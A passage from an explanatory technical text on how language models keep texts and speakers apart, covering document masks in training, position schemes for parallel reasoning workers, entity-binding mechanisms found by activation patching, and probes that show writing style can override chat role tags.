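Training still made a difference. Of the three versions with the ordinary mask, the one trained on similar documents had the lowest proportion. Zhao and colleagues could not fairly include the masked version in this test, because it had never been able to attend across a separator in training. When they repeated the test with a line break between the documents instead, the masked version had the lowest proportion of the four. It apparently learned to concentrate on the current text even though no unrelated document was ever visible to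 it in training.

### What masking changes in trained models

The four versions also differed in how well they predicted text and answered questions. The results below are for models with an 8,192-token context window. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so lower is better. The other columns give the percentage of correct answers.

| Documents in each training sequence | Perplexity | Text classification | Questions from memory | HotpotQA |
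|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.07 | 62.4 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Same source | 8.85 | 66.0 | 7.9 | 10.6 |
| Similar wording | 8.29 | 69.5 | 8.2 | 14.5 |
| Separated by a document mask | 8.08 | 71.2 | 11.0 | 12.6 |

The mask improved perplexity most on computer code, where perplexity fell from 7.50 with random documents to 5.01. Zhao and colleagues suggest that unrelated context is especially harmful when a model learns code. The perplexity test somewhat favors the masked model because it presents each document alone, and the mask also kept documents separate during training. But that model also did best at text classification, where each prompt contained 48 worked examples in sequence.

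One alternative explanation is that some training sequences repeat more of their words, which earlier research had linked to better learning from examples in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues compared how steeply word frequencies fall off within each version's sequences. Same-source and masked sequences were almost identical on this measure, at 1.951 and 1.952, yet the masked model classified 71.2% of texts correctly and the same-source model 66.0%, so repetition alone can't explain the gap. Masking slowed training by about 4% in their implementation.

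HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining facts from several passages, is the exception in the table. The model trained on similar documents without a mask scored 14.5% on it, compared with 12.6% for the masked model. The smaller-window versions scored 10.3% without a mask and 8.3% with one. The scores varied by about half a point to one and a half points, so the difference is only suggestive. A plausible reason for it is that training without a mask lets a model practice connecting related documents.

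### When separation does harm

Packing can also separate text that belongs together. If the software cuts a document in two, the second part begins a new sequence and cannot attend to the first. In an example from Ding and colleagues, a news report gives the time of an earthquake as Monday at 7 a.m., and a later summary mentions "Monday morning". If the cut falls between the two, the model learns to produce a detail that nothing in its context supports.

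They also analyse the effect in a toy process. The first token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and every later token independently copies it with probability $p$. Take $p = 0.9$. A model trained on complete sequences that sees a 1 first will correctly give the next token a 0.9 chance of being 1. A model trained on sequences that lack the first token has only ever seen noisy copies, so it treats the 1 as another noisy copy. The chance that two copies agree is

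$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

and this is the probability it gives. The model relies too little on its context even with unlimited training data, because the context it needed was always missing.

To avoid unnecessary cuts, Ding and colleagues pack whole documents into sequences with little wasted space. Only documents longer than the context window still need cutting, and the number of sequences grew by less than 0.01%. Models with 7 and 13 billion weights trained this way made up to 58% fewer statements that contradicted or went beyond the given text. Their scores for following the context rose by a relative 16.8%.

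If a document mask separated the user's message from the assistant's reply, the model couldn't attend to the question while writing the reply. Chat models therefore need signals that distinguish messages while letting information pass between them. Ordinary chats use role tags, but researchers have also tried other signals in systems where several streams of text grow at the same time.

### Several writers with one cache

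In *Hogwild! Inference*, Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues (2025) run several copies of one model, called workers, on the same problem. The workers share a key-value cache, so each can attend to the others' words as soon as they appear. With two workers, Alice and Bob, the cache has one block for the prompt and shared history and one for each worker's current text.

Each worker gets its own ordering of these blocks, with its own text always last. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens, Alice has written 20 and Bob has written 30. Leaving out the short headings between blocks, the positions are:

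| | Prompt | Alice's text | Bob's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Alice's view | 0–99 | 130–149 | 100–129 |
| In Bob's view | 0–99 | 100–119 | 120–149 |

Both workers therefore continue from the end of their own text, as a model does in ordinary generation. But the same word now has two positions, one in each worker's view. Rodionov and colleagues handle this by storing each block as though it began at position 0 and rotating the newest query to match. This avoids computing separate keys and values for each view or rotating thousands of stored keys at every step, either of which would take a lot of computation.

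For Alice's newest token, at position 149, the software makes three copies of the query, rotated by 149 steps for the prompt's keys, 49 for Bob's and 19 for Alice's own. Bob's last token is number 29 in its block, so its offset from Alice's token is 49 − 29 = 20, as in the table. With two workers, each step needs six rotated queries, however long the text is.

If the blocks kept growing, Alice's own text would push Bob's latest words further away. After 5,000 tokens each, Bob's newest word would be about 5,000 positions from Alice's. The main version of the system therefore moves each finished paragraph to the end of the shared history and keeps only unfinished paragraphs in the separate blocks. In tests with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the simpler layout did about as well on short runs but worse on long ones.

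In this layout, a worker can identify its unfinished paragraph by position, but not its finished ones, because the history mixes paragraphs by Alice and Bob. Each finished paragraph has a header with the worker's name and the step number. The role tags don't distinguish the workers, because all of this text is inside one assistant turn. The system prompt explains the arrangement, and a heading separates other workers' unfinished text from the worker's own.

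The models coped with this without any extra training. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, two QwQ-32B workers solved 52.0% after 2,048 steps, compared with 40.9% for a single stream. By 16,384 steps the scores were 75.3% and 74.8%, so the benefit was mostly speed. A single worker with the same kind of prompt did no better than ordinary generation, which suggests that the gain came from having several workers. Two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and to a lesser extent Qwen3-4B, lost track of the task.

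Some transcripts contain explicit attribution. The software periodically inserted a question about whether the worker was duplicating work. In one case, the next text in Bob's stream said that Alice was already computing a certain term, and the stream then moved on to something else. In other cases, the stream continued without addressing the question. Order, headings, names and instructions all pointed to the same author, so these results can't show which signal the model used.

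### Giving each writer a range of positions

*Group Think*, by Hsu, Buffelli and colleagues (2025), assigns positions in two ways. The version for personal devices resembles *Hogwild! Inference*. If each of $N$ writers may produce up to $K$ tokens, the others' text takes up the first $K(N-1)$ positions after the prompt, and the writer's own $k$-th token is at position $K(N-1)+k$.

The version for data centers gives each writer a fixed range of positions that stays the same whichever writer is reading. In an example with two writers and 50 tokens each, the first writes at positions 111 to 160 and the second at 171 to 220. The software generates one token for each in turn and adds both to the cache. Each writer can then read the other's tokens with no change to the attention computation, because a token can normally attend to everything already in the cache.

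But the order of generation no longer matches the order of positions. When the first writer produces its fifth token, at position 115, it can attend to the second writer's fourth token, at position 174, so the offset between query and key is −59. The causal mask rules out negative offsets in normal training, so the model has never learned to handle them. The second writer doesn't have this problem, because all of the first writer's text has lower positions. Cesa, Hehn and colleagues point out this problem in *LaneRoPE* and note that the reordering in *Hogwild! Inference* avoids it.

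Models nevertheless did well with the general approach of the fixed scheme. When asked to list 100 male names, $N$ streams of Llama-3.1-8B initially found distinct names close to $N$ times as fast as one stream. The prompt told them to avoid duplicates, and they divided the task by language and region without further instruction. With short budgets, the shared streams did about as well as streams that could not see each other. With more streams or longer budgets, the shared streams did better because the independent ones increasingly repeated each other's work.

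This is good evidence that a model can use text from a parallel stream, but weaker evidence that the model can tell whose text it is. A writer can avoid repeating "Marcus" just by detecting that the name is already in the context, without identifying which stream put it there.

### What goes wrong when positions coincide

A simpler design would number each stream from the end of the prompt, so that Alice's 20th token and Bob's 20th token have the same position. Cesa and colleagues explain that this fails once the streams can attend to each other, because RoPE encodes only the offset between two tokens, and any token attending to these two is at the same offset from both.

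The queries and keys of a previous-token head, of the kind described earlier, hardly depend on the words. If Alice's stream reads "Ms Okafor" and Bob's reads "Mr Lindqvist" at the same two positions, the head's query at "Okafor" matches "Ms" and "Mr" equally well. The head then adds an average of the two titles to the state at "Okafor". Later layers may be able to work out which title belongs to Okafor from the meaning of the words, but not from their positions.

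*LaneRoPE* adds a second rotation for the stream. For a query at position $i$ of stream $m$ and a key at position $j$ of stream $n$, one pair of coordinates contributes

$$q^\top R\big((j-i)\theta + (n-m)\omega\big)\,k$$

where $\omega$ is the angle between neighbouring streams. Within a single stream $n = m$, and the formula reduces to ordinary RoPE. In the earlier example with a step of 0.5 radians per token, the previous token scored 0.88, and without the second rotation its twin in the other stream would score the same. If $\omega$ is 1.5 and the other stream has the next higher number, the twin scores cos 1.0, or 0.54. With $\omega = K\theta$, the formula gives the same result as moving each stream $K$ positions further along, so Group Think's ranges are a special case. *LaneRoPE* can start from there and adjust $\omega$ separately for each pair of coordinates in training.

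The method can also add a bonus $b$ to every attention score within a writer's own stream. This multiplies the weight of the writer's own tokens by $e^b$ relative to the other stream's. At $b = 5$, a token in the other stream gets only about 1/148 of the weight of an equally well-matched token in the writer's own. Cesa and colleagues began training with a large bonus so that each stream would attend to the other only when necessary.

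Cesa and colleagues then fine-tuned the query and key weights on 2,721 simulated collaborations. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, with answers limited to 4,096 tokens, the average score of a model with 7 billion weights rose from 43.6% to 54.1%. A model with 1.5 billion weights improved only from 32.7% to 34.7%. When they ran *Hogwild! Inference* on the same two models, the scores fell to 42.1% and 28.9%, possibly because its prompt did not suit them. Only *LaneRoPE* was fine-tuned, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the position schemes alone. The comparison also didn't include a model fine-tuned on the same collaborations without the second rotation, and all the tests used only two streams.

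### Keeping writers apart first and combining them later

*ParaThinker* (Wen, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses control tokens and a mask to separate several lines of reasoning on one problem. In the first stage, the model starts each line with its own numbered token, and the mask prevents the lines from attending to one another, so an early mistake in one cannot spread to the rest. In the second stage, the mask lets the model attend to all the lines and write a single answer.

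At that point the model needs a way to tell the streams apart, and *ParaThinker* gives each one its own learned position embedding. If a model adds a vector $e_n$ to every key in stream $n$, the score gains the term $q \cdot e_n$, so a query can favor that stream as a whole. The effect of a second rotation, by contrast, depends on what both the query and the key already contain.

More recent systems train models to decide when to split their reasoning. *Native Parallel Reasoner*, from 2026, does this with reinforcement learning and reports gains of up to 24.5% on eight reasoning tests with Qwen3-4B, and generation up to 4.6 times as fast. *ThreadWeaver*, also from 2026, needs no special inference software. Its model, trained from Qwen3-8B, averaged 71.9% on six mathematics tests, similar to leading models that reason in a single sequence, and was up to 1.53 times as fast. Both results reflect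 the whole training method, so they don't show how much any single signal helps keep the branches apart.

### What a mask guarantees

A mask gives the forbidden tokens an attention weight of zero, whatever the model has learned or the text contains. Separators, names and offsets only give the model information it can use to tell texts apart, and how much it uses that information depends on its training. Even the bonus in *LaneRoPE* only reduces attention to the other stream, and a strong enough match can overcome any finite bonus.

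A mask blocks only direct attention, however, and information can also travel in several steps. *Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography* (2025) describes a cache in which each new message attends only to messages the developer has chosen as its parents. Suppose message B has A as a parent, and message C has only B. No token in C can attend to A, but the model computed B's stored keys and values while B was attending to A, so facts from A may reach C through B. Two texts are fully separate only if no chain of permitted attention connects them. The document mask meets this condition because no token attends to tokens in both documents.

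The same problem arises when software reuses stored text at a new position, as in *SparseX* (2026). The cached keys still have the rotation for their old positions. If the software moves a passage from positions 40–59 to 140–159 without correcting this, attention from a query at position 170 to the token now at 150 will be computed as if they were 120 positions apart instead of 20. *SparseX* rotates the keys by another 100 positions and copies the values unchanged, since RoPE doesn't rotate values.

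This fixes the rotation but doesn't remove the information that the passage's tokens took from their original context. In every layer after the first, keys and values can contain traces of earlier text, and of the old position to the extent that the residual stream carries it. These traces can be useful to cooperating workers. If Alice used one of Bob's results in the middle of a paragraph, the stored states still reflect it after the paragraph moves to the shared history. Rodionov and colleagues warn that recomputing the states in a fixed order could lose this information, because the paragraph that comes first could no longer attend to the other.

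## How facts stay attached to the right person or object

Masks can't keep facts about different people separate within a single passage, because the model usually has to read about all of them together. In "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", the same matrices process both clauses, and every word of the second clause can attend to the first. To answer "Who loves pie?", the model must connect each food with the person who loves it. Researchers call this the binding problem. A record of which words occurred would not be enough, since "Pete loves pie, Ann loves jam" contains the same words.

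A model's weights can store that Paris is the capital of France, but a detail such as who loves pie changes from text to text. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) points out that a model must therefore represent in its activations which attribute belongs to which entity.

In the simplest method, "jam" would attend to "Pete" and copy the name into its residual stream. To answer "What does Pete love?", the model could then search for the food whose stream contains "Pete". But this fails for "Who loves jam?", because the causal mask prevents "Pete" from receiving information from "jam".

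### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a model gives both members of a pair the same abstract tag, which they called a binding ID. "Pete" and "jam" would share one tag, and "Ann" and "pie" another. When a question mentions Ann, the model retrieves the food that has her tag. The tags don't depend on the names or foods, so the first pair in any text of this kind gets the same tag.

They tested this mainly on LLaMA 30B, with short texts that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city. First they replaced the activations at "France" with those at the first country in another text. The model then placed Alice in the new country's capital but still placed Bob in Bangkok. Next they used the properties of RoPE to move the stored activations to other positions. Swapping the positions of the two names, or of the two countries, hardly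 changed the answers, so the link between a person and a country did not depend on where the tokens were.

The third test assumed that a model attaches a tag by addition. If $f(a)$ is the vector for country $a$ and $b(k)$ is the tag of the $k$-th pair, counting from 0, the activation at the country is

$$\Gamma(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)$$

Names have a similar formula with their own tag vectors. Averaged over many texts, the difference between the activations at the second country and at the first is $b(1) - b(0)$, because the countries themselves cancel out. Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should exchange the tags and leave the countries alone. The table gives the share of correct answers:

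| | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Tags of the countries exchanged | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Tags of the names exchanged | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both exchanged | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is the best evidence for the theory. After both exchanges, Alice and France share a tag again, so the original answers return. Adding random vectors instead left accuracy at 0.97 or higher.

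Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families, but they also found a question-answering task in which a model used a different method.

### Tags that record order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, investigated what the tags contain. Their texts described seven objects in seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box Z contains the". They collected Llama2-7B's activations at the box's letter in that last sentence and searched for the directions along which these varied most. In the middle layers, the boxes lined up along one direction in the order the text introduced them, whatever their letters. They called this information the ordering ID.

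They then moved the activation for Box Z along this direction. One step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map", but a third step gave "map" again, because each place in the order covers a range of values and a step doesn't always reach the next range.

An ordering ID is different from a token's position. If a writer adds a long introduction, Box M moves to a later position but is still the second box. Dai and colleagues built texts with filler words to separate order from position. Feng and Steinhardt swapped positions, and their results also suggest that the tags don't just duplicate RoPE's offsets. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes language models' reliance on such ordering information as a common research finding.

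### Lookbacks

Matching tags explains which item belongs to a question, but not how the model gets from the match to the word it outputs. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced this process in stories about two characters. In one, Bob fills a container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. Neither sees what the other does, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds.

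Prakash and colleagues call the recurring pattern a lookback. The model copies one piece of information to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token, called the address, is stored beside content the model may need later, called the payload. The other copy, called the pointer, is stored at a later token where the model needs that content. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. Because the two match, the head gives the earlier token a high weight and copies the payload from it. This arrangement is useful when a story comes before the question about it, because the model can store addresses in advance and form the pointer once the question arrives.

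To answer a question about Carla's container, the model uses two lookbacks in sequence. After the model has read the story, the word "coffee" carries the ordering IDs of Carla and her container as an address. It also carries a payload, its own ordering ID, which marks it as the second drink. When the model reads the question, it brings the IDs of Carla and the container to the last token, where they serve as pointers and retrieve "second drink". In the second lookback, "second drink" is the pointer and the word "coffee" is the payload.

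The evidence for two separate steps comes from activation patching at the last token of the prompt. Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story that reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, so that the correct answer to the same question was now "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied the last token's vector from this run into the original run:

| Layer of the copied vector (Llama-3-70B) | Answer in the original story | Likely content of the vector |
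|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | beer | "first drink" |
| After 56 | tea | the word itself |

The model answers "beer", which is wrong for both stories, because the copied vector points to the first drink, and that drink is beer in the original story.

In an experiment similar to Feng and Steinhardt's double exchange, Prakash and colleagues exchanged the ordering IDs at the characters and containers. The answer changed only if they also froze the activations at the drinks. Without the freeze, the exchange altered both the address and the pointer, so the two still matched.

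A third lookback appears when the story includes a sentence stating that one character can observe the other. Patching that sentence changed the answer only in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. Between those ranges, Prakash and colleagues had to patch both places to change the answer, as one would expect if an address in one must match a pointer in the other. It is less certain what this lookback retrieves, because the stories had only two characters. Each experiment used 80 stories that the model already answered correctly, so the findings provide little information about its mistakes.

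### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

With two or three pairs, the order of mention is enough to predict what a model retrieves. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine three mechanisms.

Positional retrieval uses the order of the clauses. If the question is about the fourth person, the last token carries "fourth" and retrieves the food in the fourth clause. Lexical retrieval uses the word in the question instead. In "Tim loves tea", the token "tea" can carry the name "Tim", so if the question is about Tim, the last token can retrieve the food whose token carries that name.

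For "Who loves tea?", lexical retrieval has the same problem as the simplest method above, because "Tim" comes before "tea" and can't carry any information from it. Reflexive retrieval solves this with a pointer that originates at the answer and points back to it. When the model reads "Tim loves tea", it copies a pointer to "Tim" into the state at "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer from the earlier "tea" and passes it to the last token, which uses it to find "Tim". Each step moves information forward through the text, as the causal mask requires.

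In ordinary use, all three mechanisms lead to the same clause. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the last token's vector from one text into another, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. The original text was "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with the question "What does Tim love?" The other text was "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with the question "What does Ann love?" In the second text Ann is in the second clause and the answer is "pie". After the patch, each mechanism predicts a different answer in the original text:

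| Mechanism | What the copied vector carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second clause" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |

If the patch had no effect, the answer would still be "tea".

The last row is ambiguous because "pie" was also the correct answer to the second text, so the copied vector might have contained the finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", a word that doesn't occur in the original. A finished answer would now make the model output "cod", while a pointer to "cod" would fail because the word isn't there to retrieve. The model did not output "cod". It did when they patched one layer later, after retrieval, so the model can output words that are missing from the text.

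They also tested the pointer's route by blocking attention. When the answer came first in its clause, they stopped the question word from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it, and accuracy fell to 6%. When the answer came later, which made lexical retrieval possible, they blocked the question word's attention to all the names and objects in every layer, and accuracy stayed at 90%. This fits the theory that a lexical signal can come from the question word alone, while a reflexive pointer has to come from the earlier text.

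### Confusion among middle items

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 billion to 72 billion weights, on two binding tasks, and tested two of the models on all ten. The main pattern was the same throughout. When the patched vector pointed to the first or last clause, positional retrieval almost entirely determined the answer. In the middle of a 20-group list, it explained only about 20% of the model's answers.

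The patch is designed to make the three mechanisms point to different items, whereas in normal text the two non-positional mechanisms point to the correct clause. The 20% figure therefore doesn't mean that models answer only 20% of questions about middle items correctly. When the researchers made positional retrieval and one of the other mechanisms point to the same item, the model consistently chose that item.

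Many of the answers that none of the three mechanisms predicted came from clauses close to the one positional retrieval indicated. Evidently the model can locate items in the middle of a list only roughly, and confuses them with their neighbours. Probes support this. They easily identified the order of the first and last groups, but the activations for middle groups overlapped, and the overlap grew with the length of the list.

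Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in one formula. Let $p$, $l$ and $r$ be the clauses that positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval indicate. The score of the candidate in clause $i$ is then

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, N(i;\, p,\, \sigma_p^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[l]\,\mathbf{1}[i=l] + w_{\text{ref}}[r]\,\mathbf{1}[i=r]$$

$N$ is a bell curve centred on clause $p$, and $\mathbf{1}[i=l]$ is 1 if $i$ equals $l$ and 0 otherwise. Lexical and reflexive retrieval each raise the score of one clause, while positional retrieval raises clause $p$ and also its neighbours, by an amount that depends on the width $\sigma_p$. At a width of half a clause, the next clause gets about 14% of the peak, but at a width of three clauses it gets about 95%, so the two are almost impossible to tell apart. The fitted width was small at the start of the list, larger in the middle and smaller again at the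 end.

They fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2b on a task with three items per clause, such as a musician, a style and an instrument. The scores below measure how similar the predicted probabilities were to the model's own after patching, with 1 for a perfect match:

| Version of the formula | Answer first in its clause | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
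| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Only positional, with no spread | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The reflexive term matters most to the formula when the answer comes first, and the lexical term matters most when the answer comes last, as the direction of attention would predict. Precise positional retrieval alone did worse than giving every clause the same probability. The paper reports 95% agreement for the full formula, but this is the average similarity of these distributions, not the share of single answers the formula predicts. Each distribution is an average over many patched runs, so the formula may do worse on individual texts.

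The mechanisms also appeared when the researchers added irrelevant sentences between the clauses, but lexical retrieval weakened, and positional retrieval gained some influence while becoming less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, information about order almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could help explain why models often miss facts in the middle of long texts.

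### How many pairs a model can keep

The number of pairs a model can handle varies greatly between models. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list that assigned one task to each name, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the names. They measured the number of pairs at which recall fell below the point halfway between chance and the model's accuracy with a single pair. Across 29 open models with up to 12 billion weights, this number ranged from 3 to 24, the most the test allowed.

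Size alone didn't explain the range. Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion weights, while Qwen2.5 reached 24 at 3 billion weights and 16 at 7 billion. Older models had a median of 3 and newer ones 16. This suggests that training matters, although the two groups overlapped and differed in many ways. Training OLMo-2 as a chat assistant left its result unchanged at 16. These models are all far smaller than today's leading ones, so the results don't show how many pairs current assistants can handle.

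### Two people on one token

A token can also carry information about more than one person. In *Slot Machines* (2026), Bogdan and Lindsey gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of several characters in a row. From the tokens about one character, a probe could read both that character's trait and the previous character's. The model represented the two traits along largely separate directions in its activations.

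The model used this second copy only for some questions. In a text like "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", patching the tokens about Bob affected the answer to "Who came after Alice?" but had almost no effect on whether the model reported that anyone was tall, or on whom it named as tall. Those answers depended on Alice's own tokens. A probe alone would have suggested that the model could find Alice's height in either set of tokens.

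Bogdan and Lindsey also wrote sentences that put two links on one word, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at saying who did what with which item. Much larger open models also made frequent mistakes, although most models were nearly perfect when each link had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did well even on the two-link sentences. How they do it is unknown, but they may keep both links on one token or spread them over neighbouring tokens.

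Unlike lists of pairs, real texts can include facts that change and objects with several relations. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) identifies a small set of attention heads that pass on binding information and retrieve the updated link after a change. In Gemma models the binding information appears in both the queries and the keys of these heads, and in Llama models mainly in the keys. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) studies texts in which a product may have been designed in one country and manufactured in another. It describes the activations as a grid with a cell for each combination of object and relation, which lets the model retrieve either country separately.

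### From owners to speakers and sources

None of these experiments tested whether a model tracks who wrote a sentence. Pete and Ann are mentioned in the text, but a message's author may appear only in a role tag. A model could track authorship with the same mechanisms it may use to track ownership, for instance by giving a speaker's name and the words that follow it a common ordering ID. Research on binding has not yet shown that models do this. Bogdan and Lindsey applied their probes to conversations between a user and an assistant, but did not test whether the model uses the information they found there.

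Behavioural tests show that models can connect statements with labelled speakers. In *Voices as Handles*, Xu, Zheng and Harwath (2026) mixed one assistant's conversations with up to ten users into a shared history. The users talked about the same topics but gave different facts, so a question such as "What hobbies did I practice?" had a different answer for each user. Qwen3.5-9B answered 71.9% of the questions correctly with speaker labels in the text and 24.2% without them. Without the labels, its accuracy on questions that required collecting several facts about one user fell from 56.9% to 0.2%.

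Xu and colleagues also replaced the text labels with vectors computed from voice recordings, and accuracy stayed at 70.4%. When they assigned the relevant statements to the wrong voices, the model gave the original answer only 3.0% of the time, so its answers depended on the labels and not just on the topic. They did not examine the model's activations, so the results don't show whether ordering IDs, the labels themselves or something else linked the statements to the voices.

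Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, intervened on activations. Their prompts attributed the same wrong answer either to a verified expert source or to the user. The three models used in this experiment followed the wrong answer 20 to 50 percentage points more often when it was attributed to the expert source. The researchers computed the average difference in activations between the two attributions and used it to shift the activations at the attribution towards "user". This shrank the gap by 55% to 61% without changing the prompt.

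This is the closest causal evidence that a model's internal record of who made a claim affects how it treats the claim. But the two attributions differed in authority, and Kumar and Chopra say their method may have changed more than the speaker's identity. Each prompt also contained only one attribution, so the model never had to tell two speakers apart. A direct test of binding would need two speakers who each make a claim. Researchers could swap the speakers' ordering IDs and check whether the model attributes each claim to the other speaker.

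The closest experiment on documents comes from *How Do LLMs Cite?* by van Dort and Heuss (2026). They gave Llama-3.1-8B a document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and asked for the capital of Uganda. They instructed the model to add a citation only if it had used the document. In a second run, they replaced the document with an irrelevant sentence. Although the question was identical in both runs, patching the activation at "Uganda" in the question was enough to add or remove the citation. That activation seems to have encoded that the same name had appeared in the document.

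The activation at the answer mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. They conclude that the model may cite a document because a name matches, in a process parallel to the one that produces the answer. With only one document, the model had to decide whether to cite, but not which source. On questions with several documents, it cited exactly the right ones in about 0.1% of 6,808 cases. Strengthening the parts of the model involved in citation raised this to 2.4%. Some correct citations probably didn't count because the model used a different format.

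*Context or Knowledge* (2026) examines how a model responds when asked, after answering a question, whether its answer came from a document or from its own knowledge. The model might consult the document again, or it might use information it left in the key-value cache while answering. To separate these possibilities, the researchers let the model answer, changed selected cache entries and then asked about the source. They found cached information linked to which source supplies the answer, even when the instructions favour the other source. This finding concerns the choice between a document and the model's training, not between two authors in the same context window.

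## Role tags and writing style in the model's internal states

In a chat, the role tag officially marks each message's source, but a model could often infer the source from the writing style. Users ask questions, tool results contain code or web pages, and a model's reasoning tends to consist of clipped notes. Tag and style nearly always agree in ordinary conversations, so a model that relied on either one would behave the same way in most chats.

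The agreement between role tags and writing style also makes the two signals hard to measure separately. An experimenter has to train a probe on text whose style is unrelated to its tag, then apply it to text whose style and tag conflict.

### Probes that learn only from tags

The role probes of Ye and colleagues, which learn from identical web text under different tags, meet the first condition. For each model, 250 passages of 1,024 tokens under five tags (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool) gave 1,250 sequences with about 1.28 million tokens. For a token with the state $h$ in some layer, the probe computes a probability for each role $r$:

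$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h + b_r)}{\sum_s \exp(w_s \cdot h + b_s)}$$

Training adjusts the vectors $w_r$ and the numbers $b_r$ until the correct tag gets a high probability. Each layer has its own probe. A token's reasoning score is the probability that the probe assigns to the reasoning role. Ye and colleagues call this score "CoTness", after "chain of thought". The user, assistant, tool and system scores are defined the same way.

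Many chat templates put the reasoning inside the assistant's turn, so the final answer starts later in the sequence. A probe could then tell reasoning from answers by position alone. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues put random filler of varying length into the reasoning block before assistant text, and matching filler at the start of the sequences for the other roles. They excluded the filler and the tags from the probes' training data.

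The researchers accepted a probe only if it identified both the tags on new web text and the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations. The second test excludes probes that work only on artificial data, but it may also bias the selection. If a model had a tag signal that conversational style tended to shift toward the wrong role, a probe for that signal would fail the second test.

The method also works better on some models than on others. According to Ye and colleagues, every model they tried clearly separated user text from assistant text, but fewer clearly separated reasoning. They ran most of their experiments on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which separates all the roles unusually well.

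### One conversation under three sets of tags

To test how the probes respond to style, Ye and colleagues used a short conversation about growing tomatoes. The user asks two questions, and gpt-oss-20b reasons before answering each one. A human reader could easily tell the three kinds of text apart. The user writes "Oh cool, thanks!!", the reasoning includes fragments such as "Keep short. We'll deliver.", and the answers are tidy lists.

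They ran the conversation through the model with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags. The table shows how strongly each kind of text scored for its original role in the middle layer:

| Text and score | Correct tags | No tags | All tagged as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text, reasoning score | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Answers, assistant score | 96% | 92% | 92% |
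| User's questions, user score | 74% | 75% | 82% |

The reasoning text in the last column had a user score of 2%. If the scores depended only on tags, its score would have been near 100%.

The probe could not have learned this from its training data, where style had no connection with the tag. Reasoning tags and reasoning style must therefore move the model's states in overlapping directions. A simplified probe with two roles shows how style can outweigh the tag. Suppose a user tag adds 2 to the log-odds of the user role and a tool tag subtracts 2. On neutral text, the probe gives the correct role a probability of about 88%. If user-like wording adds 4 along the same direction, the total under a tool tag is 4 − 2 = 2, and the probe gives the user role a probability of about 88%.

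The percentages are the probe's probabilities and don't measure how certain the model is. The probe has no option for "no role", so the 83% for untagged text means only that the model's states for that text fit reasoning much better than the other roles. They may still differ in some ways from its states for tagged reasoning.

Ye and colleagues also tested which features of style affect the reasoning score. They took passages in user messages that resembled gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and reworded them while keeping the content. The original passages averaged 79%. Changing "we" and "us" to the third person lowered the average only to 75%, while replacing the phrase "The user" lowered it to 65%. Turning the clipped syntax into ordinary sentences lowered it to 42%, and fully paraphrasing the passages lowered it to 20%.

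In this model's template, reasoning starts directly after a tag, so an opening "The" has no space before it and becomes a different token from "The" in the middle of a text. Only the token without the space raised the reasoning score. Because this cue comes from the template, tag and style are not sharply distinct.

### Four models and 200 conversations

Ye and colleagues then repeated the test on four models with 200 real conversations from two public collections. They kept the users' messages and let each model write its own replies, so that the assistant text had that model's own style. In the conflicting version, they put the whole conversation inside tool tags. These are the scores of the users' messages:

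| Model | User score, user tags | Tool score, user tags | User score, tool tags | Tool score, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 3.8% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
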